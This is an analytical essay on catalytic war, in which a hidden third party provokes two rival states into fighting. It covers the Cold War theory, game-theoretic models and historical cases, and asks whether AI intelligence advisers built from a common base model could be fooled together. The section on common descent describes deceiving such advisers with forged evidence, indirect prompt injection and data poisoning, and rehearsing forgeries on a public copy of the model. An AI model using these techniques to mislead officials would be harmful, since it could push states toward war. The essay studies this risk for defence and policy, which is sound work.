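# Catalytic escalation through weaknesses common to rival states' AI advisers

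## Catalytic war, from the Cold War idea to AI advisers

Catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately provokes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. By 1960, American strategists were using the term for their fear that a smaller power would push the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange and then benefit from their ruin. No such war took place. The idea has come back into discussion as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and one version concerns the AI systems that summarise intelligence and suggest options to officials. If two rival governments rely on systems with a common origin, those systems may have the same blind spots, and a provoker who finds one might mislead both governments with the same deception, though no such case is known.

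### A fifth way for a war to start

The fear grew out of the expected spread of nuclear weapons. In 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them. American officials spoke of the "Fourth Country" problem, which the Wilson Center's note on a State Department paper from that year explains as the likelihood that another state, perhaps France or China, would be next. The National Security Archive (2005) dates the first American intelligence estimate on the problem to 18 June 1957.

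Herman Kahn (1960), an American strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, discussed catalytic war in an article on the hazards of the arms race. He listed five ways a war could start, roughly from what he considered most to least probable: accident, contests of nerve in which each side commits itself and expects the other to back down, deliberate calculation, escalation from a smaller crisis, and catalytic war. He thought even accident was improbable. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above 1 in 10 a year, and added that nobody could estimate it realistically.

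Kahn gave the third party two possible motives. An ambitious power, ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world, might get the top two to destroy each other and so climb two places. People usually discussed this version, and it was a major reason some of them feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Kahn thought it much more likely that the third party would be a desperate power with a problem that only a wider war could solve. His example was an India that was losing a war with China and would use any means to get the United States to strike China and Russia. He also imagined Chinese leaders, under pressure over Formosa (Taiwan), telling Moscow that they would strike the United States the next day and that the Americans would then hit the Soviet Union whether or not it joined in. He was willing to apply the term "catalytic" to any case in which a state draws larger ones into a war, which would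 include the First World War, with Serbia and Austria as the instigators.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and one of the main theorists of deterrence, remarked in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a catalytic war might begin. He retold the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the Americans and the British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Someone has a few minutes to identify the attacker and probably gets it wrong. Schelling suspected that the escalation was too easy, since Shute had also included two large countries that were planning a war anyway.

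Catalytic war differs from accidental and inadvertent war. An accidental war, on Kahn's list, begins with a false alarm, a mechanical or human error, or an officer who acts without orders, and nobody intends it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, used "inadvertent" for wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values, and he studied how the states' own security policies produce them. In a catalytic war, someone does intend the outcome, though neither of the states that end up fighting needs to have wanted it.

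The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense. A state with what he calls a catalytic posture threatens, in a crisis, to reveal or ready a small nuclear capability so that a powerful patron will step in to rescue it. The patron knows who is pressing it and why. Kahn's desperate third nation doesn't fit neatly into either sense, since his Chinese example involves an open threat to drag an ally along. The concern with AI advisers is catalytic war in the narrower sense, in which a hidden provoker leads two states to fight each other by mistake.

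### Why many strategists thought it unworkable

Kahn did not find the ambitious version plausible. He found it difficult to believe that any government could decide to run such risks and then carry out the plan. More importantly, he thought, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. A third party would then find it much harder to start such a war than people imagined, although he would not call it impossible for one that tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

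Other passages of the same article support the objection. Kahn thought it most unlikely that an attack by a single aircraft would start a war. He was writing about a deranged American pilot, but the point applies equally to a third party with one or two bombs, because such a small attack does not look like an attempt to disarm anyone. He held that a commander with an ambiguous radar warning could take temporary precautions but must wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. He also believed that leaders who were consciously in control of events would much rather back down, and accept the risk of doing so, than make war certain.

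Schelling argued that whether a government can safely wait for better evidence before striking depends on its incentives. "Accidents do not cause war", he wrote; decisions do, even when the trigger is somebody's mischief. A government can wait if it gains nothing by striking an hour before its enemy and loses nothing by striking an hour after. Submarines, hardened silos and airborne aircraft make this possible because they can retaliate after a surprise attack. They also make it easier for the enemy to wait, since he knows that the other side is in no hurry and so has less reason to hurry himself. Schelling also proposed that, after an accident or possible mischief by a third party, Washington and Moscow should have a way to assure each other that neither was treating it as an attack. Hotlines later served this purpose.

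On this reasoning, a provocation fails against two calm governments with secure forces but may succeed against two frightened ones with vulnerable forces. Kahn made much the same point in *On Thermonuclear War*, in passages reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). He argued that when both sides are open to a disarming first strike, even a minor crisis or accident may make each side fear a surprise attack, and that fear may start the war. The sceptics' case therefore depended on a forecast that the superpowers would build forces they did not need to use quickly, and on the hope that newer nuclear powers would do the same.

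Attribution was a weaker defence, as Kahn (1962) recognised in *Some Problems in the Near Future*. He asked how a nation should react if missiles from Polaris-type submarines destroyed two of its cities. Several states might own such submarines, and nothing about the missiles would show which had fired them. A third power could attack with less danger to itself if everyone was sure to blame an obvious suspect, so the rivalry between the two victims protects the provoker. Suitcase bombs might allow private groups to do the same. Kahn also foresaw counterfeit incidents, in which a large power might stage the firing of a missile by a small one to justify disarming it. That would be a false flag, an act disguised to look like the work of someone else.

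In Kahn's account of accidental war, one side takes a precaution after an ambiguous warning. The other side mistakes the precaution for preparation to attack and makes a defensive move of its own. The first side treats this move as confirmation of the warning and goes further, until neither side can stop. Kahn's sequence needs only a false signal to begin, and a third party could deliberately supply one.

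### Johnson's revival

The idea then received little attention until James Johnson (2021) revived it in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies then at Dublin City University, acknowledged that many considered catalytic war unworkable. He dropped the assumption that the provoker needs a nuclear weapon, arguing that deception through digital systems is becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring one or making a "dirty bomb" (a device that scatters radioactive material). A terrorist group without physicists or uranium could then attempt what Kahn had imagined a nuclear state doing. Johnson later wrote in War on the Rocks that catalytic escalation, like accidental and inadvertent escalation, is unintentional, which is accurate from the point of view of the two states that fight.

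In a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Johnson explains why he thinks catalytic war has become easier to provoke. Modern command systems collect so much data that officials struggle to establish where an item came from, and overwhelmed decision makers may take more risk. Psychologists call it automation bias when operators trust a machine so much that they fail to notice its false alarms and omissions. Forgery has also become easier, and people tend to accept fakes that fit their beliefs, even ones that are simple to debunk. He adds that people under pressure judge quickly and by intuition, and that leaders in a crisis expect the worst of a rival.

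The argument relies on three fictional scenarios. In the first, a non-state group launches a cyber operation against two rival states, and each blames the other. One state, believing that an attack is imminent, strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. In the second, a third party floods social media and open-source intelligence platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear launchers. The state's rival cannot verify the material but strikes under pressure from its military command. In the third, a state hires hackers to forge a video in which a second state's senior commanders plot a surprise attack on a third state. The hackers leak the video into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence systems. The third state strikes, and the second escalates because it fears for its leadership.

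Only the first of these is what Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack, in which the provoker targets both states and convinces each that the other is responsible. In the other two, the provoker deceives one state and leaves the second to react to a real strike. The difference affects how easily the two governments could stop the escalation. Johnson concedes that in the launcher scenario the accused state might reassure its rival through a back channel. It could do so because it knows that its launchers have not moved. If both governments hold what looks like evidence against each other, a denial from either sounds like part of the plot, and Schelling's reassurance has to overcome suspicion on both sides.

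Much of the argument is assertion, and some of its steps rest on phrases such as "easy to imagine" and "in theory". The summary doesn't estimate what such an operation would cost, now or in 1960, so the fall in cost is an inference from cheaper tools. Johnson grants that an attack on nuclear early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but predicts that AI will lower the threshold. The incidents he cites are real, and they show that forgeries circulate. They include a hoax text alert about toxic fumes in Louisiana in 2014 and a fake 2017 video of an American bomber dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a Lithuanian building. The incident closest to his thesis is a false 2016 report about an Israeli nuclear threat, which prompted Pakistan's defence minister to post a veiled warning on Twitter.

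The decision to strike is the step that needs most support. In each scenario a government starts a war on the basis of unconfirmed material, which Kahn and Schelling thought a government with secure forces would not do. Johnson answers that some governments lack that security or patience, and he points to forces on high alert, launch-on-warning postures, very short decision times, and submarine commanders who hold launch authority in advance. Schelling, too, would have expected mischief to work under roughly these conditions. The disagreement is therefore limited to how common they are and whether AI makes them worse. Zatsepina (2026) argues that it does. On her account, realist theories of deterrence expect the threat of mutual destruction to make leaders cautious, but AI brings speed, opacity and algorithmic bias into their decisions. Her argument is conceptual, with Russia as its case,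 and does not establish how large the effect would be.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) gives AI systems the central role. In its "2030 Flash War" scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. China's AI command systems classify the collision as a provocation and recommend countermeasures, Taiwan's systems classify the countermeasures as aggression, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In a second story, an American ship's AI system mistakes a reconnaissance flight by Chinese drones for an attack. Johnson defends such fiction as a way to expose paths to conflict that ordinary analysis may miss, a fair but modest claim. Neither story involves a third party. The hypothesis about AI advisers combines the provoker from the 2021 scenarios, which do not require AI systems on both sides to fail together, with the joint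 failure in "2030 Flash War", and adds a reason why the failures might coincide.

### AI advisers and common descent

An AI adviser is a system built on a language model that summarises intelligence, assesses a rival or suggests options to officials, who still make the decisions. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, condense reports and draft recommendations. An adviser does not launch weapons, but it influences officials through what it shows them and what it leaves out. The Arms Control Association's review of James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* quotes him as saying that delegating decisions to machines is a continuum, from purely human judgment to full machine autonomy. An adviser belongs towards the human end. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, an account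 of a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that he expects AI tools to influence every stage of decision making whether or not a person remains "in the loop".

Few organisations train a large language model from scratch, because doing so takes a great deal of computing power and data. They usually take a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can be adapted for many specialised systems, and train it further on their own documents. Some developers publish their foundation models for anyone to download, so a defence ministry in one country and a contractor in a hostile one can start from the same model. A system's model lineage is the base model, training data or "teacher" model from which it came.

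Two advisers might share a flaw in several ways. Both may be adapted from one base model and may keep some of its habits, including mistakes. One may have learned from the other's outputs (distillation). Their developers may have trained them separately but on largely the same public web pages, and so both picked up the same falsehoods. Or the models may be unrelated but fetch the same documents when they answer a question (retrieval). The weakness then lies in the sources, and replacing one of the models would not remove it.

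A provoker could exploit a common flaw with false evidence, such as a forged image or report; with a document containing hidden instructions that the model obeys when it reads the page (indirect prompt injection); or with text slipped into the training data long before the crisis (data poisoning). If both advisers were built from the same public base model, the provoker could also test forgeries in private on a copy of that model until one worked, then hope that it also worked on the advisers. This carry-over, known as transfer, is far from guaranteed, because further training, different instructions, another working language and access to secret files all make related systems behave differently.

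Common descent between rival states' AI advisers could help a provoker by making it more likely that one forgery misleads both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forgery has a one in ten chance of misleading each adviser. It misleads both one time in a hundred if the two systems err independently, and one time in ten if they are in effect the same system. For two systems with an equal error rate p, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 for independent systems and 1 for identical ones. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the chance is 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent systems. The tendency of two systems to go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict is called correlated error, and the hypothesis depends on its size.

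If both advisers misread one forged report in the same way, they will blame the same state. If that is State B, its officials will know the report is false. A double-sided attack therefore needs a different deception. It could use an ambiguous event, such as sabotage by unknown attackers, that each adviser tends to blame on its own government's rival, or a pair of mirrored forgeries, one for each capital, that exploit the same weakness. Either way, a common flaw means the provoker needs to find only one weakness, but the deception must still be tailored to two readers.

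### The links in the chain

For a provoker to start a war in this way, five things have to happen.

1. The planted material reaches both advisers.
2. Both advisers misread it in the same way, so that each points to the rival.
3. Officials on both sides believe their advisers.
4. Each side acts before checking.
5. The provoker stays hidden.

Common descent bears mainly on the second link, and on the first where both advisers search the same public sources. It does not directly affect the other three, which depend on people, procedures and military postures. The Cold War sceptics based most of their case on those three, and Kahn's "stops" would remain in place even if two models' errors were highly correlated. The fifth link has a time limit because exposure can prevent a war only if it comes before the two sides have acted, though the prospect of later exposure may still deter the provoker.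 The chain can also do harm without leading to war, since a government that raises its alert level on bad advice gives its rival a real reason to worry. The following sections test these links against theory, past cases, experiments and agreements between states.

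## Formal models of a third party who sets two rivals against each other

Whether a government acts on a provocation before checking it depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when that expectation is enough to start a fight. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, was an early theoretical article on catalytic war.

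Fifty years later two economists, Sandeep Baliga of Northwestern University and Tomas Sjöström of Rutgers University, published a full mathematical model of provocation. Their paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, discusses extremists and provocateurs rather than catalytic wars. One of its examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped to spark a Palestinian uprising, the Second Intifada. Another is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, sponsored. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president, who had been trying to suppress militant groups, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The model explains how provocation can work even when, as in both these cases, everybody can see roughly who the provocateur is and what he wants.

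### The conflict game

There are two countries, A and B. A leader in each chooses between a hawkish action and a dovish one, at the same time and without knowing the other's choice. "Hawkish" could mean stockpiling weapons, sending soldiers into disputed territory or going to war. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side is hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
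| **Own side is dovish** | −d | 0 |

Here μ is the gain from being aggressive against a rival who is not, d is the loss from staying dovish while the rival attacks, and c is a leader's cost of acting hawkishly. Each leader knows their own c but only the probability distribution of the rival's. The function F describes this distribution, with F(x) being the probability that a leader's cost is x or less.

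Suppose a leader thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability p. Acting hawkishly then yields μ(1 − p) − c on average, and acting dovishly yields −dp. The difference is μ − c + (d − μ)p, so the leader is hawkish when c is no greater than μ + (d − μ)p. Every leader therefore has a cutoff, and a leader whose cost lies below it attacks. If the rival uses a cutoff x, the probability that the rival is hawkish is F(x), and the best cutoff in reply is

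Γ(x) = μ + (d − μ)F(x).

In equilibrium, both sides use a cutoff that is the best reply to itself, so that Γ(x) = x. Baliga and Sjöström prove that exactly one such cutoff exists if some leaders have costs so low that they would always attack and others have costs so high that they never would, and if costs vary enough that they do not bunch around one value.

How each rival responds to the other then depends on whether d is larger than μ. If it is, Γ slopes upwards, and each side's hostility makes hostility more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), an article in his business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, Baliga explains the idea with Schelling's story of a homeowner who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each suspects that the other may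 fire first. If d is smaller than μ, Γ slopes downwards, and a leader who expects aggression backs off. Baliga and Sjöström link the first pattern to the spiral of fear before the First World War and the second to the 1930s, when a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler.

In these terms, the secure forces on which Kahn's and Schelling's arguments relied lower d, and vulnerable forces raise it.

Invented numbers, not taken from Baliga and Sjöström, illustrate the rule. Let μ = 0.5 and d = 3, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. Then Γ(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x, the equilibrium cutoff is 1, and each side is hawkish with probability 0.2. Leaders with a cost below 0.5, a tenth of all leaders, would attack even a peaceful rival. Another tenth, with costs between 0.5 and 1, attack only out of fear. Both sides are hawkish 4 per cent of the time, and at least one is hawkish 36 per cent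 of the time.

### A provocateur whom everyone can see

Baliga and Sjöström then add a third player, an extremist with influence in country A. He has the same payoffs as A's leader except that his cost c is negative, so he enjoys A's aggression. He still prefers B to be dovish. As a political insider, he knows A's leader's c, but he doesn't know B's. Both governments know exactly what he wants. He can only send a public message, which has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

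Such a message matters because of when the provocateur sends it, even though A's leader learns nothing from it and B knows its sender is a troublemaker. The provocateur gains only when A's leader would stay peaceful if left alone but would fight if B looked likely to, so he provokes only in those cases. If A's leader is going to attack anyway, or would never attack, a provocation only puts B on guard, which the provocateur doesn't want.

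B's leader can work this out. After a provocation, B's leader expects A to turn hawkish and does the same, unless the cost is above d. A's leader expects that reaction and turns hawkish too, so both expectations come true. With the invented numbers, provocations occur at costs between about 1.08 and 2, or about 18 per cent of the time. After a provocation, A is certain to be hawkish and B is hawkish with probability 0.6. Overall, both sides are hawkish about 16 per cent of the time, four times as often as without the provocateur.

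The provocateur's silence also does harm. Baliga and Sjöström compare it to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. If he says nothing, B learns that A's leader is not one of the wavering ones, who would have kept the peace. In the example, B is hawkish with probability 0.23 after silence, slightly above the original 0.2. All types of leader on both sides would be better off without the provocateur, including A's most hawkish leaders, who share his aims.

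The provocateur cannot manipulate the game when d is smaller than μ. Any message that made B more hawkish would then make A back down, which the provocateur doesn't want. He would always choose whichever message kept B calmest, so B would learn nothing from it. Only a pacifist can manipulate the game in that setting. A peace rally in country A signals weakness, B becomes more hawkish, and A gives way. The provocateur can succeed if there is a little doubt about which kind of rival B is, but not if there is a great deal, because he can't start a spiral of fear if B will probably retreat.

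Baliga and Sjöström note that the game always has another equilibrium, in which both sides behave as if the provocateur did not exist, so their proof shows that provocation can work but not that it must. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that the tricky part is that both sides have to ignore the provocateur, and the two give reasons why governments might not manage this. A leader's proposal of calm could be a trap, because everyone prefers a calm rival and so even a leader who plans to attack would make it. A leader who does not react may also look weak, as Jimmy Carter did over the Iranian hostage crisis. If leaders also receive a political reward for reacting that exceeds d − μ, and some technical conditions hold, the peaceful equilibrium disappears and provocation is the only outcome left.

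In extensions of the model, a second provocateur who works on B's leader does not necessarily make matters worse. If he stays silent, A learns that B is not wavering, which makes A harder to frighten. A provocateur who doesn't know the mind of A's leader is gambling, because his provocations may rouse B and leave A dovish when tension is low. They are more likely to succeed when tension is already high and both sides are likely to be hawkish. A costly signal, such as an act of violence, changes little as long as the provocateur is still willing to send it.

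The evidence for the model consists of cases that fit it. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that there was no terrorist activity before Pakistan's army attacked at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, which makes sense if the ISI knew that the army needed no encouragement. The attacks of 2001 and 2008 came when Pakistan's leaders were less interested in confronting India. But Baliga and Sjöström chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and other explanations may fit them equally well.

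### What changes when the evidence is planted

Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur wants only one side to be hawkish, whereas a catalytic provoker who attacks AI advisers wants both sides to fight. A provoker who openly wanted a general war would have no influence in their game, because he would send the inflammatory message every time, whatever A's leader was like, and the message would carry no information. Baliga and Sjöström use the same reasoning to prove that a pacifist is powerless when d exceeds μ, because he wants both sides calm and always sends the calming message. To have any influence, a catalytic provoker must hide his purpose or make his message look like something else.

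Baliga and Sjöström note in their conclusion that provocateurs gain extra power when nobody can tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. Their example, from the former Pentagon official Daniel Ellsberg, is the return of American naval patrols to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 with the mission of provoking an attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the highest levels of the American government had approved. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, by contrast, Indian officials clearly distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government.

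The model also differs in who receives the message. In the game, private messages would be useless to the provocateur because he influences A's leader only by publicly provoking B. Each side reacts because it knows that the other has seen the same thing. Planted evidence would reach each AI adviser separately, and each adviser would present it as its own state's discovery. The hoax telephone calls in the 2008 crisis also went to one recipient at a time. A government that receives such material doesn't know that its rival has received anything, so the chain of reasoning that makes public provocation work never starts. The provocateur has to create fear in each capital directly by raising p, the probability that each leader assigns to an attack by the other. The resulting beliefs are also inaccurate because they start from a false report, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium each side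 correctly predicts that the other will become more aggressive.

The cutoff rule still holds under these changes, because a leader who wrongly believes that p is high acts just like one who is right. But the model's explanation of where that belief comes from has to be replaced with one based on attribution.

### Whom a false flag imitates

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a government that knows it may have been attacked but cannot be sure by whom. The model is motivated mainly by cyberattacks. It has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack. The defender sees a signal representing all the evidence about origin, such as the location of servers or the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

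Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes a defender can make. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it was a simulated attack by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators first attributed break-ins at military networks to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

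The defender again follows a cutoff rule, retaliating against a suspect if y exceeds 1 − β. Here β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, given the evidence, and y is the benefit of punishing the guilty party, on a scale where the loss from hitting an innocent one is 1. If y is 0.25, for example, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. The value of β depends on both the technical evidence and how likely each suspect was to attack before that evidence came in. When one state becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then face less risk of retaliation and attack more often.

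In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise its operations as another's. Other things being equal, it imitates a state more often if that state is more aggressive, or if that state's attacks are easier to detect, identify or copy. Ease of identification helps the imitator because, when a state's own attacks usually point clearly to it, evidence against that state is strong and the imitator escapes suspicion. Baliga and colleagues cite American findings that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, and that Russian hackers used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

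As with Kahn's unidentified missiles, the rivalry between two states makes it easy for a provoker to pose as either one when attacking the other. Baliga himself makes the connection to war in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), remarking that anyone who hopes for a war between the United States and China has every reason to stage a hack that looks Chinese.

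The same logic partly protects victims. A defender who knows that others imitate China will trust Chinese-looking evidence less. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why Washington was so reluctant to retaliate over Titan Rain and GhostNet, two espionage campaigns that investigators traced to China. A provoker who imitates a notorious suspect therefore has to convince a victim who knows that others often do the same.

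Better attribution can also weaken deterrence. In one numerical example, the United States sees evidence of an attack from North Korean servers, but it may be a false alarm. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after such evidence two-thirds of the time. American analysts then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, though it appears in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they find it, the United States always retaliates. When they don't, they treat its absence as some evidence of a false alarm, so the United States retaliates only a third of the time, and North Korea raises its rate of attack to a third. A forger who can fake only the servers now triggers retaliation half as often as before, while one who can also copy the snippet triggers it every time. An AI adviser that occasionally produces near-certain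 attributions might give a skilled forger the same opening.

The deterrence model leaves out the most important motive in a catalytic war, which is the provoker's wish to see the wrong state suffer retaliation and hit back. Attackers in the model do not care whether someone else suffers retaliation, and the model ends with the defender's response. Measures that strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more likely may therefore help a catalytic provoker. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that a blanket policy of overwhelming retaliation would invite this kind of exploitation, and that governments should hold back when the evidence is noisy. The model also has only one defender, so it does not cover two defenders making the same mistake at once.

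### How much a common weakness adds

The 2012 payoffs can give a rough answer, though the following illustrative calculation uses invented figures and comes from neither paper. As before, μ is 0.5, d is 3 and c is spread evenly between 0 and 5. Planted evidence that works convinces a government that its rival will attack with probability 0.8. The government's cutoff then rises from 1 to 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.5, and its probability of being hawkish rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A government that the provoker fails to deceive notices nothing, and its probability stays at 0.2.

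| The provoker deceives | Both sides hawkish | At least one side hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| neither side | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| one side | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| both sides | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The provoker would rather deceive both sides than one, but he can't be sure of succeeding. Suppose each deception works with probability s = 0.1, and let φ be the correlation between the two successes. By the formula for correlated errors, the chance that both work is s² + φs(1 − s). This is 1 per cent when φ is 0 and 6.4 per cent when φ is 0.6, so a substantial common weakness makes it more than six times as likely that both deceptions work.

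The effect on the outcome is far smaller. The overall chance that both sides are hawkish rises from about 5.3 to 5.8 per cent, and the chance that at least one is hawkish falls from about 40.7 to 40.2 per cent.

The reason is that correlation does not change how often the provoker deceives a given government, so each side is hawkish 23 per cent of the time whatever the value of φ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5). Correlation only makes him more likely to deceive both governments on the same occasion. In effect, it replaces two occasions on which he deceives one side with one on which he deceives both and one on which he deceives neither. In the table, the chances of mutual hawkishness add up to 0.20 for the two single successes and 0.29 for the double success and the failure, a gain of 0.09 per swap. Raising φ from 0 to 0.6 makes 5.4 such swaps per 100 occasions, which adds about half a percentage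 point to the chance of mutual hawkishness. The corresponding sums for the chance that at least one side is hawkish are 1.20 and 1.11, so that chance falls by the same amount.

With h for the probability that an undeceived side is hawkish and Δ for the increase that deception causes, the chance that both are hawkish is

(h + sΔ)² + φs(1 − s)Δ².

Only the second term depends on the correlation, and it is small here because s is small and a deceived government is hawkish only half the time.

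The relevant column of the table depends on how a war starts. If one government's strike is enough, as in most of Johnson's scenarios, the provoker does slightly better when the two advisers share no flaws, because he has two separate chances to provoke a strike. A common flaw helps him only if war requires both sides to be hawkish.

Common descent could help the third party more if rehearsing on a public copy of the base model raises s. Doubling s to 0.2, with no correlation, raises the chance of mutual hawkishness to 6.8 per cent and the chance that at least one side is hawkish to 45.2 per cent. Both increases are larger than any the correlation produced. Laboratory measurements of transfer between models are relevant to s as well as φ.

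### When correlation matters more

The modest result depends on assumptions that could be wrong. One is that each rival attacks a fifth of the time even when nobody deceives it. Suppose instead that the threshold for war is high, so that each side is hawkish only 1 per cent of the time if nobody deceives it but still half the time if somebody does. This happens when μ is about 0.02 and d is about 3.1, which means that each government gains almost nothing by attacking a peaceful rival but loses a great deal if it is unprepared. Mutual hawkishness then rises nearly fivefold, from 0.35 per cent with independent deceptions to 1.6 per cent when φ is 0.6. In the limiting case, where neither side is ever hawkish without deception, the risk grows by the full factor of 6.4.

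The calculation also assumes that neither government can see whether the other is alarmed, but alerts and troop movements are often visible. If both sides believe planted evidence, each will see the other preparing and take it as confirmation. If this makes each side certain of an attack, the cutoff moves to d and the probability of being hawkish becomes 0.6. The effect of deceiving only one side is harder to predict. The deceived government might see a calm rival, doubt its evidence and return to a 0.2 probability of being hawkish. Or its own preparations might frighten the rival, whose leader would correctly put the chance of an attack at 0.5 and become hawkish with probability 0.35.

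| Assumption | Both hawkish, φ = 0 | Both hawkish, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| High threshold for war | 0.35% | 1.6% |
| Visible alarm, and a calm rival reassures | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Visible alarm, and an alarmed side frightens its rival | 6.8% | 7.0% |

If a rival's calm reassures a government, the alarm caused by deceiving only one side dies down. The provoker then has to deceive both, so a flaw common to their AI advisers is valuable to him. If alarm spreads from one government to the other, deceiving one is enough to disturb both, and a common flaw adds almost nothing. The rivals' ability to see each other's reactions therefore strengthens the case for worrying about common flaws only if governments treat a rival's calm as evidence that the threat is not real. A suspicious government might instead treat it as concealment.

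A high threshold may also not hold in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe warning rules under which, at least in normal times, only a high-confidence assessment of a threat leads to the conference at which a leader decides whether to launch. During a severe crisis between the United States and Russia, a positive indication from a single tactical sensor system would be enough for high confidence, and the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action would count as a positive indication. These rules concern missile warning and don't involve AI advisers. But if political judgment loosens in the same way, a provoker who waits for a crisis would face governments closer to the original example than to the cautious pair. Their risk of war would be higher, and a flaw common to their advisers would account for less of it.

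## Past cases of false evidence planted in a crisis

Governments have acted on false evidence during confrontations, and in 2008 one caller appears to have tried to deceive two nuclear-armed rivals on the same night. The five cases below date from 1967 to 2018, before officials had advisers built on language models, so they bear on the steps in catalytic escalation that depend on people rather than machines.

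### A Soviet warning to Egypt, 1967

In the spring of 1967 Israel and Syria were skirmishing along their border, and Israeli officials were publicly threatening to bring down the Syrian government. On 13 May the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt, Syria's ally, that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Hassan Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War in the Middle East?*, uses Egyptian minutes and interviews with participants to identify at least three channels for the report. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it in Moscow, and Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry each received it in Cairo. President Gamal Abdel Nasser may well have taken the repetition for confirmation, although all three messages came from the Soviet Union.

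The next day Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer issued a battle order, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* reproduces. He cited "reliable reports" of huge Israeli concentrations on the Syrian border and treated Israel's public threats as support for those reports. Egyptian troops moved into Sinai. Parker's *The June War* describes what happened next. On 16 May Egypt asked the United Nations force on the border to redeploy, and on 18 May it asked the force to leave altogether. Five days later it closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, knowing Israel would regard this as grounds for war. Israel attacked on 5 June.

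Historians agree that the report came from Moscow and was wrong, but not on whether Soviet leaders knew this. Isabella Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues that they did, and that they meant to draw Egypt into provoking an Israeli strike. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* counters that Moscow did not intend to start a war. Elbahtimy's evidence supports the second view. When Egypt's defence minister, Shams Badran, visited Moscow in late May, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him that Egypt had achieved enough and asked what more it wanted. Soviet generals were reluctant to supply new anti-aircraft missiles, and a senior diplomat privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war.

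But these talks took place almost two weeks after the false report, and Soviet leaders who had wanted a limited crisis might have behaved the same way once they saw it getting out of hand. The signals were also mixed, since the Soviet defence minister told Badran, as Badran was leaving, that Soviet forces were nearby and could come to Egypt's aid.

Whatever Moscow intended, it gave its warning to the Arab side. Israel reacted to real troops in Sinai and a real blockade, as the second state does in Johnson's one-sided scenarios. By the time Kosygin urged restraint, Egypt had closed the strait and the UN force had left. Correcting the original report would no longer have settled the crisis, because Egypt now had gains to defend whether or not the report was true.

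### Hoax calls to Islamabad and Delhi, 2008

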